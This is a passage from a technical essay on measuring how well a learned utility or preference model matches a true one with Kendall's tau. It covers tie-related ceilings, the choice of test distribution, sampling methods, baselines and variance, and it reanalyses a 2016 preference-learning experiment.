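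Newson developed a related method that uses a search tree and also gives confidence intervals. It took 51 seconds to process 65,536 observations on a desktop computer of the time, compared with almost 12 hours for the direct method.

### The ceiling that ties impose

Suppose the true utility ties a share t of all pairs. A tied pair can't be concordant, so S is at most N(1 − t), and dividing by N gives

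tau-a ≤ 1 − t.

An appendix to *Swap distance minimization in SOV languages. Cognitive and mathematical foundations* (2023), a paper on word order, proves a slightly more general version, in which t is the share of pairs tied in either ranking.

For tau-b, suppose that the learned utility has no ties. Then N_learned is N and N_true is N(1 − t), so the divisor is N√(1 − t) and

tau-b ≤ N(1 − t) / (N√(1 − t)) = √(1 − t).

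In the bank example, t is 0.3, so the ceilings are 0.70 for tau-a and 0.84 for tau-b, as in the third row of the table. If the learned utility also has ties, the ceiling for tau-b is √(min(N_true, N_learned) / max(N_true, N_learned)), and the ceiling for tau-a stays at 1 − t or falls.

The same problem arises wherever many observations share one value. *Kendall's tau estimator for bivariate zero-inflated count data* (2022) deals with counts that include many zeros. It derives the range of values its estimator can take, on the grounds that nobody can judge the strength of an association without knowing that range. A utility with a constraint similarly leaves a large group of configurations tied at the lowest value.

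### The constrained rows of 2016

We can estimate the ceilings for the three constrained test utilities in the SigOpt experiment by assuming that the 10,000 configurations were uniform over the whole range with independent metrics, and that all infeasible configurations had the same true utility. With the constraint f₂ > 0.6, a configuration is feasible with probability 0.4. Both configurations in a pair are infeasible with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so t is 0.36 and the ceilings are 0.64 for tau-a and 0.80 for tau-b. We calculate the other two rows in the same way.

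| Test utility | Feasible share | Ceiling for tau-a | Ceiling for tau-b | Best published score | Score divided by tau-b ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.800 | 0.689 | 0.86 |
| min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6, f₃ < 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.154 | 0.392 | 0.326 | 0.83 |
| max 2f₁f₂/(f₁ + f₂) s.t. f₃ > 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.098 | 0.312 | 0.265 | 0.85 |

All three scores are above the ceiling for tau-a and below the ceiling for tau-b. This suggests that the published figures are tau-b, but Dewancker and colleagues do not state the version of tau or the distribution of the held-out configurations. They say that their simulated users rated two infeasible configurations as equal, but do not say what values the test utility gave such configurations in the final scoring.

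Chance variation in the held-out set is too small to explain the excess over the tau-a ceilings. A different distribution could explain it, but only if the feasible shares were at least 0.44, 0.18 and 0.14. For the last row, that means nearly three times as many configurations with f₃ above 0.95 as a uniform distribution would produce. Tau-c doesn't explain the excess either, because with this many distinct values it nearly equals tau-a.

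The ceilings don't rule out gamma or Somers' D, both of which can reach 1. If the published figures were either of these, the low-scoring rows would be real failures. Tau-b seems much more likely, partly because common software returns it. SciPy's early 2016 version offered only tau-b, though we don't know whether the experiment used SciPy. The scores also fall almost in step with the tau-b ceilings, which would be quite a coincidence if the figures were another version.

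If the learned utility has no ties, dividing tau-b by its ceiling gives Somers' D. Tau-b is then S / (N√(1 − t)), and dividing it by √(1 − t) gives S / (N(1 − t)), which is S / N_true. Dividing tau-a by its own ceiling gives the same result. Newson defines Somers' D this way, as the tau-a between two variables divided by the tau-a of one of them with itself, which is the share of pairs that variable doesn't tie. In his data on 74 cars, fuel consumption has a tau-a of 0.947 with itself and 0.686 with weight, so Somers' D is 0.72.

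The corrected scores of 0.86, 0.83 and 0.85 therefore describe only the pairs that are not tied under the true utility. They correspond to about 93, 92 and 92 percent of these pairs in the correct order, so the constrained utilities score in the same range as the six without a constraint. But most of these pairs compare a feasible configuration with an infeasible one, so the scores are weak evidence that the learned utilities rank feasible configurations well.

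They are also upper estimates, because ties in the learned utility would lower them. If the learned utility in the second row was exactly 0 wherever f₃ exceeded 0.6, as in the earlier example, it tied 16 percent of all pairs, and its corrected score is 0.76 instead of 0.83.

Dividing by the ceiling also widens the gaps between the three ways of choosing questions. In the last row, it raises pair entropy's score from 0.265 to 0.85 and single entropy's from 0.209 to 0.67. Each score is a mean of only five runs with no published spread, so it is hard to say how much of the difference is luck.

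### When a predicted tie is an error

The coefficients differ in how they treat a pair that the true utility orders but the learned utility ties. Gamma leaves the pair out. Tau-a and Somers' D count it in the divisor but add nothing to S, so it scores 0, halfway between a correct answer (+1) and a wrong one (−1). A score of 0 seems right when a program has to use the learned utility to choose between the two configurations. If the program settles ties by tossing a coin, it will be right half the time and score 0 on average.

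A stricter version, which the Workshop on Machine Translation used in several years, counts such a tie as a full error. Deutsch and colleagues show why this is a mistake, using MaTESe, a translation metric that gives many tied scores. MaTESe gets −0.459 under the strict version, but breaking its ties at random would raise this to about 0.15 without adding any information about the translations.

In the opposite case, the true utility ties a pair that the learned utility orders. Somers' D leaves such pairs out, which is reasonable if the learned utility is used only to choose a system, because the bank loses nothing whichever of two equally good systems is ranked first. Deutsch and colleagues, however, count such pairs when evaluating translation metrics. In their English–German data, expert ratings tie 53 percent of pairs, mostly because neither translation has any errors, so a metric that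 scores them differently is wrong. They propose a pairwise accuracy that counts a pair as correct if the metric either orders it correctly or correctly predicts a tie.

In their example, six translations have true scores of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric matches all the ties but swaps the last two translations, so it gets 14 of 15 pairs right, an accuracy of 0.93. Another gives the translations six different scores in increasing order. It orders all nine untied pairs correctly but misses the six ties, so its accuracy is 0.60. Gamma is higher for the second metric (1, against 0.78 for the first), and tau-b is nearly the same for both (0.78 for the first and 0.77 for the second).

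This accuracy would work badly for a utility with a tight constraint. Under the assumptions used for the last row of the 2016 table, the true utility ties 90 percent of pairs. A learned utility that gives every configuration the same value would be 90 percent accurate, while one that orders every untied pair correctly but predicts no ties would be 10 percent accurate. The problem is milder in the translation data, where a constant metric scores 0.534 and the best real metric scores 0.605.

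Deutsch and colleagues use a procedure they call tie calibration to help metrics that rarely give equal scores. It treats two scores as tied if they differ by less than a threshold, and picks the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. For one language pair, a threshold chosen on one year's data did not carry over to the next year's, possibly because the share of tied pairs had risen from 23 to 41 percent. Deutsch and colleagues choose the threshold on the test data and argue that this is fair for comparing metrics. In a held-out test of a learned utility, choosing the threshold on separate configurations would be safer, because otherwise the test data are used to fit what is being tested.

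If either utility gives every configuration the same value, tau-b is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. This can easily happen with a small held-out set. If only 5 percent of configurations are feasible, a random set of 20 has no feasible ones with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Leaving such cases out of an average can distort comparisons. In the translation data, the average tau-b is 0.281 for MaTESe and 0.270 for another metric, Metric-X, but the MaTESe average covers only 773 groups of translations, against 1,133 for Metric-X. On the same 773 groups, Metric-X averages 0.296, which is higher than MaTESe's average.

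Urbano and Marrero (2017), in *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation*, distinguish using tau to measure an observer's accuracy against a true ranking from using it to measure agreement between two observers when no true ranking exists. Testing a learned utility against a known true utility is the first use. This favours Somers' D as the main score, because it treats the two utilities differently and counts only the pairs that the true utility does not tie.

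### What to report

A report should at least name the version of tau it uses, as some recent evaluations of AI systems do. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) specifies tau-b for scoring 22 models that judge other models' answers, some of them reward models. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) specify tau-b for comparing rankings of language models and say they chose it because of ties. Their simulation has 11 models, two of them equally good by design. One tied pair in 55 gives a ceiling of 0.98 for tau-a and 0.99 for tau-b, so the version hardly matters there. It matters much more in the last row of the 2016 table, where the tau-b ceiling is more than three times the tau-a ceiling.

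A tester should therefore also report the share of pairs that each utility ties and the resulting ceiling on tau-b. If the inference about 2016 is right and the learned utility had no ties, the last row would read "tau-b 0.265; ties 90 percent (true) and 0 percent (learned); ceiling 0.312; Somers' D 0.85". It also helps to state how many runs had no defined score and how close two values must be to count as equal. Better still, the tester can publish the numbers of pairs that are concordant, discordant, tied by the true utility only, tied by the learned utility only, and tied by both. A reader can calculate tau-a, tau-b, gamma and Somers' D from these five counts.

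## Choosing where the held-out configurations come from

The counts of concordant and discordant pairs depend on which configurations the tester draws, so tau measures how well the two utilities agree under a particular *sampling distribution*, the probability distribution from which the held-out configurations come. Drawing more configurations makes the estimate more precise for that distribution but doesn't show how well the utilities agree under any other.

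### One pair of utilities, many scores

Suppose two metrics, f₁ and f₂, each range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The true utility is f₁ + 2f₂ and the learned utility is f₁ + f₂, which gives f₂ too little weight. We can calculate tau exactly for several sampling distributions.

If we draw the configurations uniformly from the unit square, one configuration is better on both metrics in half of all pairs. The learned and true utilities order these *dominated pairs* the same way. The other half are *trade-off pairs*, in which each configuration is better on one metric. Let a be the size of the difference in f₁ and b the size of the difference in f₂. The learned utility ranks the configuration with the higher f₁ first when a > b, and the true utility does so only when a > 2b, so they order the pair differently when a is between b and 2b.

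Both a and b have the density 2(1 − x), so a > b with probability 1/2, and a > 2b with probability

∫ 2(1 − b)(1 − 2b)² db = 7/24, with b running from 0 to 1/2.

The utilities therefore order 1/2 − 7/24 = 5/24 of the trade-off pairs differently. This is 5/48 of all pairs, so τ = 1 − 2 × 5/48 = 19/24, or about 0.79.

Now suppose that the system can't get beyond the quarter circle f₁² + f₂² = 1. This curve is the *efficient frontier*, the set of achievable configurations that no other achievable configuration dominates. Each point on it has an angle θ, with f₁ = cos θ and f₂ = sin θ, so the true utility is √5 × cos(θ − 63.4°) and the learned utility is √2 × cos(θ − 45°). Of any two configurations on the frontier, each utility is higher for the one whose angle is closer to its peak. That is the larger angle if the midpoint of the two angles is below the peak, and the smaller angle if the midpoint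 is above it. A pair is therefore discordant exactly when its midpoint lies between 45° and 63.4°.

If the angles are uniform from 0° to 90°, the midpoint exceeds 45° with probability 0.5 and exceeds 63.4° with probability 2 × (26.6/90)² = 0.174. The discordant share is the difference, 0.326, so τ = 1 − 2 × 0.326 = 0.35.

The table adds some other distributions, calculated in the same way.

| Held-out configurations | Tau |
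|---|---|
| Unit square, uniform | 0.79 |
| Unit square, trade-off pairs only | 0.58 |
| Frontier, f₂ uniform | 0.63 |
| Frontier, angle uniform | 0.35 |
| Frontier, f₁ uniform | 0.17 |
| Frontier, angle uniform from 35° to 55° | 0.00 |
| Frontier, any angles between 45° and 63.4° | −1.00 |

Part of the drop from 0.79 to 0.35 comes from losing the dominated pairs, which any utility that rises in both metrics orders correctly. Sampling from the frontier also requires specifying how the points are spaced, because spacing them evenly by f₁, by angle or by f₂ gives scores from 0.17 to 0.63 on the same curve. In the last row, every pair is discordant because moving from 45° towards 63.4° raises the true utility and lowers the learned one.

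### The case for each source

Drawing held-out configurations from the whole range of metric values, as Dewancker and colleagues did, makes sense when the feasible region is unknown or likely to change, as it is with heart allocation policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example of what a narrower test could miss. A user ranks three options A, B, C, but the program has learned the order A, C, B. It chooses correctly as long as A is available, but once A is gone it picks C, the worst option.

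Much of the whole range may be irrelevant. Its best point is always the corner where every metric is perfect, and any utility that rises in every metric ranks that point first. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) discusses a similar problem in choosing which questions to ask. A box of outcomes that is too small may leave out relevant ones, while one that is too large wastes questions, especially when the metrics are correlated and the achievable region fills little of the box. The same trade-off applies to choosing test points.

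Another option is to draw random settings and run the system to get the metric values. Khan, Dietrich and Wirth (2022), in *Efficient Utility Function Learning for Multi-Objective Parameter Optimization with Prior Knowledge*, did this with 10,000 settings for each of four simulated problems. They ranked the outputs by a known "expert" utility and by the learned one, and averaged tau over five trials. With 50 training examples and some prior knowledge about the shape of the utility, their full method reached an average tau of 0.94 on two standard benchmarks, 0.80 on a car side-impact problem and 0.77 on a water-planning problem.

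The water problem has three settings and five outputs, so its achievable outcomes form at most a three-dimensional surface in a five-dimensional space. A point drawn uniformly from that space would almost never be achievable. Drawing the settings at random avoids this problem, but the result still depends on how the tester scales each setting. For a learning rate between 0.0001 and 0.1, about 90 percent of uniform draws are above 0.01, compared with only a third if the tester draws the logarithm uniformly.

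A tester can also use only feasible configurations. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue for this in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, for reward functions learned from behaviour. Their example is a home robot teleporting across a room. The training data contain no such event, so the reward learned for it is likely to be arbitrary, and including such cases can ruin a comparison of two rewards. They accept that two rewards that differ only on impossible events could justifiably count as different, and they recommend their approach where the environment is unlikely to change after training. Their objection to infeasible configurations is weaker for the 2016 experiment, which drew its training questions from the same full range as its test points.

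The efficient frontier is a natural choice when the utility rises in every metric, because the best achievable configuration must lie on it. Every pair of configurations on it also involves a trade-off, and those pairs are the hard ones to rank. However, Lin and colleagues point out that people are often interested in only part of the frontier. They also mention preferences that don't rise steadily, such as wanting a material that is neither too stiff nor too flexible, in which case the best option may not be on the frontier.

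The last option is to test on the configurations an optimiser will try. This is closest to actual use, but the optimiser's path depends on the learned utility, so two learned utilities would be tested on different configurations and their scores would not be comparable. In the example, testing on configurations around the learned peak, between 35° and 55°, would give a tau of 0. Pooling the candidates from several optimisers and adding some random configurations would make the test fairer. If real measurements are expensive, the tester could use the method of Lin and colleagues, which generates plausible outcomes from a statistical model of the system, given the experiments so far.

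Gleave and colleagues tested how much the source matters. Their measure, EPIC, gives the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. It removes differences that can't affect the best behaviour, then uses the Pearson correlation over a chosen distribution of *transitions*, or steps from one state to the next. In a simulated maze, they took transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. For four learned rewards, the distance to the true reward changed by less than a factor of two across these sources, and their order stayed the same. But another reward, designed to break the measure, was wrong only near one rarely visited place. Its distance to the true reward was 0.017 with the random policy, 0.00005 with the expert and 0.397 with the mixture.

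They recommend "broad coverage over plausible transitions", and this seems right for configurations too. A sensible default is to compute the main score on a broad random sample of feasible configurations and a second score on the frontier. Khan and colleagues note that companies usually store only the final, good results, so records of past projects are a poor substitute. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) raises the related concern that EPIC and the measure Wulfe and colleagues propose both assume that the sample contains nearly all possible transitions.

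### Scoring feasible pairs separately

A broad sample can hide the comparisons that matter most. Suppose a share q of the held-out configurations is feasible and the true utility ties all the infeasible ones. Two random configurations are both feasible with probability q², and the true utility orders the pair with probability 1 − (1 − q)². Dividing the first by the second gives the share of ordered pairs in which both configurations are feasible:

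q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q).

The table applies this to the three constrained test utilities from 2016, again assuming uniform configurations. The fourth column is for an imaginary learned utility that separates feasible from infeasible configurations perfectly but orders the feasible ones at random. The last column repeats the earlier estimates of Somers' D.

| Constraint | Feasible share | Ordered pairs with both feasible | Somers' D from the constraint alone | Estimated Somers' D in 2016 |
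|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₂ > 0.6 | 0.40 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| f₂ > 0.6, f₃ < 0.2 | 0.08 | 4.2% | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| f₃ > 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.6% | 0.97 | 0.85 |

The remaining 75 to 97 percent of ordered pairs test only whether the learned utility ranks feasible configurations above infeasible ones. In the last two rows, the learned utility from 2016 scored lower than the imaginary one based only on the constraint. It must have ranked some infeasible configurations above feasible ones, because a utility that separated the two groups perfectly would score at least 0.92 and 0.95 in those rows, even with every pair of feasible configurations in the wrong order.

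The estimates also imply that the score on feasible pairs is at least 0.45 in the first row, if the learned utility has no ties. In the other two rows, it could be anything from −1 to 1.

The remedy is to report both tau among the feasible configurations and the share of mixed pairs in which the feasible configuration ranks higher. The second score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC). If the program already knows the constraint, such as a fixed budget, it can filter out the infeasible configurations, and only tau matters. If it has to learn the constraint from the user's answers, the AUC matters too, because ranking even one infeasible configuration first can lead the program to choose it.

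This would have required nothing extra in 2016. If 5% of 10,000 configurations are feasible, those roughly 500 configurations form nearly 125,000 pairs. With 500 held-out configurations, only about 25 would be feasible, forming 300 pairs, so a smaller test would need to deliberately sample more feasible configurations.

Separate scores also make it easier to compare problems. Suppose a learned utility has a tau of 0.5 on feasible pairs and 0.9 on mixed pairs. When the feasible share is 0.40, its Somers' D is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.80. When the share is 0.05, its Somers' D rises to 0.89 only because the feasible region is smaller.

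### Why narrow ranges give lower scores

Testing only on feasible or good configurations usually lowers tau for another reason, which statisticians call *restriction of range*. Suppose the true utilities are uniform from 0 to 1, and each learned value equals the true value plus an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. Tau is then 0.79 over the whole range and 0.50 within any third of it. The errors are the same size everywhere, but the true utilities within a third are closer together, so the errors reverse a larger share of pairs.

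Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range*, show how this can mislead researchers. An earlier paper had found that automatic metrics for scoring news summaries disagree about high-scoring summaries, which suggested a particular weakness at the top of the range. Bhandari and colleagues divided the summaries into the bottom, middle and top thirds of the scoring range and found that the metrics disagreed within every third, not just the top. For example, tau between BERTScore and MoverScore was 0.66 over the full range but 0.30, 0.40 and 0.33 within the three thirds. Tau changed little for a few pairs of very similar metrics, such as ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, where it fell from 0.92 to between 0.82 and 0.85.

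Conversely, adding a few terrible options raises tau. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) examines a reported tau of 0.89 between two rankings of 75 search systems, one based on human judgements of relevance and the other on a language model's. Tau fell to 0.84 without the 15 lowest-ranked systems. The drop is modest, but the tester could have made it larger or smaller by choosing which weak systems to include.

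A low tau among good configurations still matters, because the program has to choose among them. *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), which reviews ways to predict the accuracy of neural network designs with little computation, reports tau both for all designs and for the most accurate 5 percent. But a lower tau in the top group doesn't show that a learned utility is less accurate there. To show that, the tester would have to compare the top group with other bands of the same width, as Bhandari and colleagues recommend.

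### Drawing points from a constrained region

The simplest way to sample a feasible region uniformly is *rejection sampling*, which draws points from the whole cube and discards the infeasible ones. If 5% of the cube is feasible, it needs about 20 draws for each point it keeps. This takes little time if checking a point takes a microsecond, but a lot if each check requires training a model.

Rejection sampling works poorly in high dimensions. For example, a point drawn uniformly from a cube lands inside the largest ball that fits in it 79 percent of the time in two dimensions, 0.25 percent in ten and about one time in 40 million in twenty. Pereira and colleagues report the same problem for software settings, where choosing options at random and then filtering can produce too many invalid configurations.

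*Hit-and-run* sampling avoids the wasted draws by staying inside the region. It starts from a feasible point, picks a line through it in a random direction, and moves to a uniformly random point on the part of the line inside the region. After enough repetitions, the position is close to uniformly distributed over the region, provided the region is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it).

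The number of steps needed depends on the number of dimensions, n, and the region's shape. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024) gives a general bound that grows roughly as n²(R/r)², where R/r is larger for more elongated regions. For a region rescaled to have the same variance in every direction, *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes* (2022) proves that about n² steps are enough, though the number rises quickly as the required accuracy increases. *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) greatly reduces this dependence on accuracy for starting points that are already spread over the region. In twenty dimensions n² is 400, which compares well with 40 million draws even after allowing for the constants and logarithms these bounds omit.

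Hit-and-run explores a thin region slowly unless the program rescales the region first. In a strip of length 1 and width 0.001, a line through a typical point stays inside for more than 0.1 only if its direction is within 0.6° of the strip's long axis. Only about one step in 160 has such a direction, so most steps are very short. A version of hit-and-run handles non-convex regions, but if the region consists of separate pieces, the sampler may stay in one piece for a long time. Successive points are also similar, so a tester should keep only points that are many steps apart.

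Quasi-random designs spread the points more evenly than independent draws. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 points cuts the range of each metric into 1,000 equal slices and puts exactly one point in each slice. This works well for a full cube with few metrics, but filtering out infeasible points destroys the even spacing, and the design doesn't raise the share of points that are feasible. In high dimensions, even spacing along each metric also doesn't ensure even coverage of the whole space. Cutting each of twenty metrics in half makes 1,048,576 cells, and a set of 10,000 points leaves at least 99 percent of them empty.

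On/off settings need other methods. Pereira and colleagues explain that a constraint solver can list valid configurations but tends to return clusters of similar ones. A program that can count the valid configurations can sample them uniformly by picking a random number k up to that count and returning the kth configuration. Some researchers do this with binary decision diagrams, which compactly store all the valid combinations.

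None of these methods normally produces points exactly on the efficient frontier, because the frontier has no volume. The tester can approximate the frontier by drawing many feasible configurations and keeping those that none of the others dominates, but the resulting points are unevenly spaced.

### Moving a score to another distribution

If a tester already has a sample from one distribution, p, reweighting can sometimes estimate tau for another distribution, q, without new configurations. Give each configuration x the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and each pair the product of its two weights. With s = 1 for a concordant pair, −1 for a discordant pair and 0 for a tie, the new estimate is

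τ_q ≈ Σ wᵢwⱼsᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where both sums run over all pairs.

Reweighting increases the variance, because a few configurations with large weights can dominate the sums. A common rule of thumb for the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted configurations that would be about as informative, is (Σw)² / Σw². In the frontier example, reweighting 1,000 configurations from uniform angles to uniform f₁ reduces the effective sample size only to about 810.

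Larger changes in distribution reduce the effective sample size more, especially with many metrics. Suppose p is uniform over the cube and q gives more weight to good values, with density 2f for each metric independently. The effective share is 3/4 for one metric and (3/4)ᵐ for m metrics, so 10,000 configurations give an effective sample of about 5,600 with two metrics and about 560 with ten. Wulfe and colleagues mention the same weakness in methods that reweight recorded behaviour to judge a new policy.

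Reweighting also can't supply configurations that q produces but p never does, so even a very large sample from the unit square can't give the score on the frontier. The ratio q/p matters for guarantees too. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on the reward lost by optimising the wrong reward function. It is proportional to K, a bound on how much more often a transition occurs in use than in the test. They therefore advise leaving unlikely or impossible transitions out of the test, since covering them takes probability away from other transitions and makes K larger.

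### Keeping training and held-out configurations apart

A well-chosen distribution doesn't help if information leaks from the held-out set into the fitting. The easiest mistake is to split the comparisons at random when the test is meant to cover new configurations. Khan and colleagues compare every pair of training examples, so 50 examples give 1,225 comparisons. If a fifth of these were held out at random, each configuration would still appear in about 39 training comparisons. A program could also infer many of the held-out answers, since x over y and y over z imply x over z. Khan and colleagues avoid this by testing on new random settings. A tester with a fixed collection should divide the configurations first and use only comparisons within each part.

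Near-copies cause a subtler leak. Engineering records often contain several versions of one product that share most of their settings, and a random split puts some versions in the training set and others in the held-out set. If the learned utility will be used on new products, the tester should hold out all versions of some products. When Khan and colleagues use their learned utilities for optimisation, they similarly imitate a new product variant by fixing one setting at a value that did not occur in training.

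The tester should also set the held-out configurations aside before the program chooses its questions, and use other data to decide when to stop or which model to keep. Otherwise the program may ask about configurations that will later be used to score it, or the tester may pick a model that happens to suit them. Holding out whole products does leave fewer independent cases. Khan and colleagues' trial on a real car component covered seven product variants. Each variant could supply thousands of configurations, but they would still show how the learned utility performs on only seven products.

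## Reading the score against baselines and sampling error

A learned utility that ordered configurations at random would have an average tau of 0. Statistical software often reports a p-value that tests tau against random ordering, but that is too low a standard when every metric is known to be good. Interpreting the score fairly requires a stronger baseline and an estimate of how much the score would change with a different sample.

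### Points for dominated pairs

Suppose that the held-out configurations have N metrics, all better when higher, with independent and continuous values. The first of two random configurations is better on any one metric with probability 1/2, so it's better on all of them with probability (1/2)ᴺ. The second has the same chance, so the share of dominated pairs is

d = 2 × (1/2)ᴺ = 2^(1 − N).

This is one half for two metrics, one quarter for three and 1/256 for nine.

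Any increasing utility correctly orders pairs in which one configuration dominates the other. The product model of Dewancker and colleagues is increasing for any parameter values, so it orders all these pairs correctly before the user answers any questions. Wang, Branke and Poloczek (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble*, build monotonicity into neural networks by making all the weights positive.

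Since tau is an average over pairs, we can split it into two parts:

τ = d + (1 − d) × τ_trade-off,

where τ_trade-off is the tau computed only on trade-off pairs. Random search's score of 0.8756 for the test utility f₁ + 2f₂ then becomes (0.8756 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.751. With two independent metrics, the overall tau also happens to equal the share of trade-off pairs in the correct order, here 87.56 percent.

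The questions in 2016 covered only trade-off pairs, but the test covered all pairs. In effect, the model received full marks for half of the test with two metrics and a quarter of it with three. This also distorts comparisons between problems, because an overall tau of 0.80 means 0.60 on trade-off pairs with two metrics but 0.73 with three.

An increasing utility that guesses at random on trade-off pairs has an average tau of d, so for two metrics 0.5 is a more sensible baseline than 0. Its lowest possible tau is 2d − 1, when it gets every trade-off pair wrong. With two metrics this minimum is 0, which happens when the true utility depends only on f₁ and the learned one only on f₂.

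The formula for d no longer holds if the metrics are related. With two metrics, a dominated pair is one that both metrics put in the same order, so d = (1 + τ_m)/2, where τ_m is the tau between the metrics themselves. If accurate systems tend to be expensive and τ_m is −0.6, only a fifth of pairs are dominated. No pairs on the efficient frontier are dominated. The tester can count the dominated pairs in the held-out set and report tau on the rest.

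Dominated pairs are still informative for a model that doesn't assume an increasing utility, such as an ordinary Gaussian process. Wang and colleagues tested their models on randomly selected pairs and found that their increasing network predicted preferences more accurately than a Gaussian process. Some of that advantage may come from dominated pairs, and scoring dominated and non-dominated pairs separately would show how much.

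### What equal weights would score

Another baseline is a guess that uses no answers from the user. The simplest such guess adds the metrics with equal weights, after flipping any that should be low. We can calculate its tau for the linear test utilities of 2016 if we assume the metrics are independent and uniform from 0 to 1.

Let the true utility be f₁ + kf₂ and the guess f₁ + f₂. The unit-square example worked through k = 2, and the same steps work for any k of at least 1. In a trade-off pair where f₁ differs by a and f₂ by b, the guess prefers the configuration with the higher f₁ half the time. The true utility does so when a > kb, which has probability

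q = ∫ 2(1 − b)(1 − kb)² db = 2/(3k) − 1/(6k²), with b running from 0 to 1/k.

They therefore disagree on 1/2 − q of the trade-off pairs, which is half that share of all pairs, and

τ = 1 − 2 × ½ × (½ − q) = ½ + q.

For k = 10, q is 0.065 and tau is 0.565. For k = 2, tau is 19/24, as before. With a third metric, the guess f₁ + f₂ + f₃ misorders one pair in nine against f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃, so tau is 7/9. Against 5f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃, the same guess has a tau of about 0.635, computed by numerical integration.

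| Test utility | Equal weights | Scores in 2016 | Equal-weights errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ + 2f₂ | 0.792 | 0.854–0.876 | 30–40% |
| f₁ + 10f₂ | 0.565 | 0.942–0.962 | 87–91% |
| f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃ | 0.778 | 0.781–0.849 | 1–32% |
| 5f₁ + 2f₂ + f₃ | 0.635 | 0.831–0.874 | 54–65% |

The last column compares the shares of discordant pairs. In the first row, equal weights misorder 10.4 percent of pairs and the best of the three methods misorders 6.2 percent, which is 40 percent fewer.

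The second row shows a lot of learning. In the third, the lowest score is 0.7805, for pair entropy. The program asked 30 questions to reach that score, but it is only 0.003 above a guess that needed none, so a tau of 0.78 is less impressive than it looked when compared only with 0.

Equal weights is a strong guess only when the true weights are similar, so other simple rules are worth trying too. Ranking by f₂ alone gives τ = 1 − q, which is 0.708 against f₁ + 2f₂ but 0.935 against f₁ + 10f₂. Most of what the program learned in the second row was therefore that f₂ matters far more than f₁. The remaining improvement, from 0.935 to between 0.942 and 0.962, is small.

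We can extend the comparison to the constrained utilities if we again assume that the published scores are tau-b and that all infeasible configurations tie. For "min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6", equal weights have a tau of 0.76 on pairs of feasible configurations. They rank the feasible configuration higher in 85.3 percent of mixed pairs, which corresponds to a tau of 0.707. Feasible pairs make up a quarter of the ordered pairs and mixed pairs the rest, so Somers' D is 0.25 × 0.76 + 0.75 × 0.707 = 0.72. Multiplying by the ceiling of 0.80 gives a tau-b of 0.58, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in 2016.

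For "min f₁ s.t. f₂ > 0.6, f₃ < 0.2", the same calculation gives a tau-b of 0.320. Random search (0.295) and single entropy (0.315) scored lower, and pair entropy scored slightly higher (0.326). Even after allowing for ties, these scores show almost no sign that the program learned anything useful from its 30 questions. For the last test utility, which requires f₃ > 0.95, equal weights score about 0.18 and the 2016 methods score 0.21 to 0.26.

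Noise may also lower the highest tau that can be expected. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) ranks eight language models on a full set of test questions and on a smaller set retrieved by its search tool. A small set gives a noisy ranking, so tau would be below 1 even if both sets measured the same skill. The paper therefore also compares the full ranking with rankings from random subsets of the full set, each the same size as the retrieved set, and averages the results over 50 trials. Only a tau below this average counts as evidence that the retrieved questions measure something different. Noise limits tau for a learned utility in a similar way if the program works from noisy measurements of the metrics while the tester computes the true utility from exact values.

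### Fifty million pairs, ten thousand configurations

Tau computed on the held-out sample estimates what the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Kendall tau metric*, calls the population version: the probability that two independent draws are concordant minus the probability that they are discordant.

10,000 configurations form 49,995,000 pairs, but each configuration appears in 9,999 of them. If the learned utility badly misplaces one configuration, thousands of pairs can become discordant. Treating the pairs as independent observations would therefore greatly overstate the score's precision.

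Kendall's tau is the average of a function s(x, y) over all pairs of observations in the sample, where s(x, y) is 1 if x and y are concordant and −1 if they are discordant. Hoeffding called this kind of average a U-statistic and developed the theory for it in *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*.

The variance of the average depends on how the scores of different pairs vary together. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture 25* goes through the counting. Two pairs with no configuration in common have a covariance of 0. Two pairs that share one configuration have a covariance we can call ζ₁, and a pair has covariance ζ₂ with itself. Adding these up over all combinations gives the formula that *Fast estimation of Kendall's Tau and conditional Kendall's Tau matrices* (2022) applies to tau:

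variance = 2/(n(n − 1)) × [2(n − 2)ζ₁ + ζ₂].

Here ζ₂ is the variance of a single pair's score, 1 − τ², and ζ₁ is the variance across configurations of each one's average score against all possible others. For large n, the ζ₂ term hardly matters and the variance of the estimated τ is about 4ζ₁/n. It therefore falls as 1/n, even though the number of pairs grows as n².

If the two rankings are unrelated, we can work out both terms. A configuration ranked above a share p of the others by the true utility and a share r by the learned one has an average score of (2p − 1)(2r − 1). Each factor has mean 0 and variance 1/3, so ζ₁ is 1/9. Since tau is 0, ζ₂ is 1. The formula then becomes

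variance = 2(2n + 5)/(9n(n − 1)).

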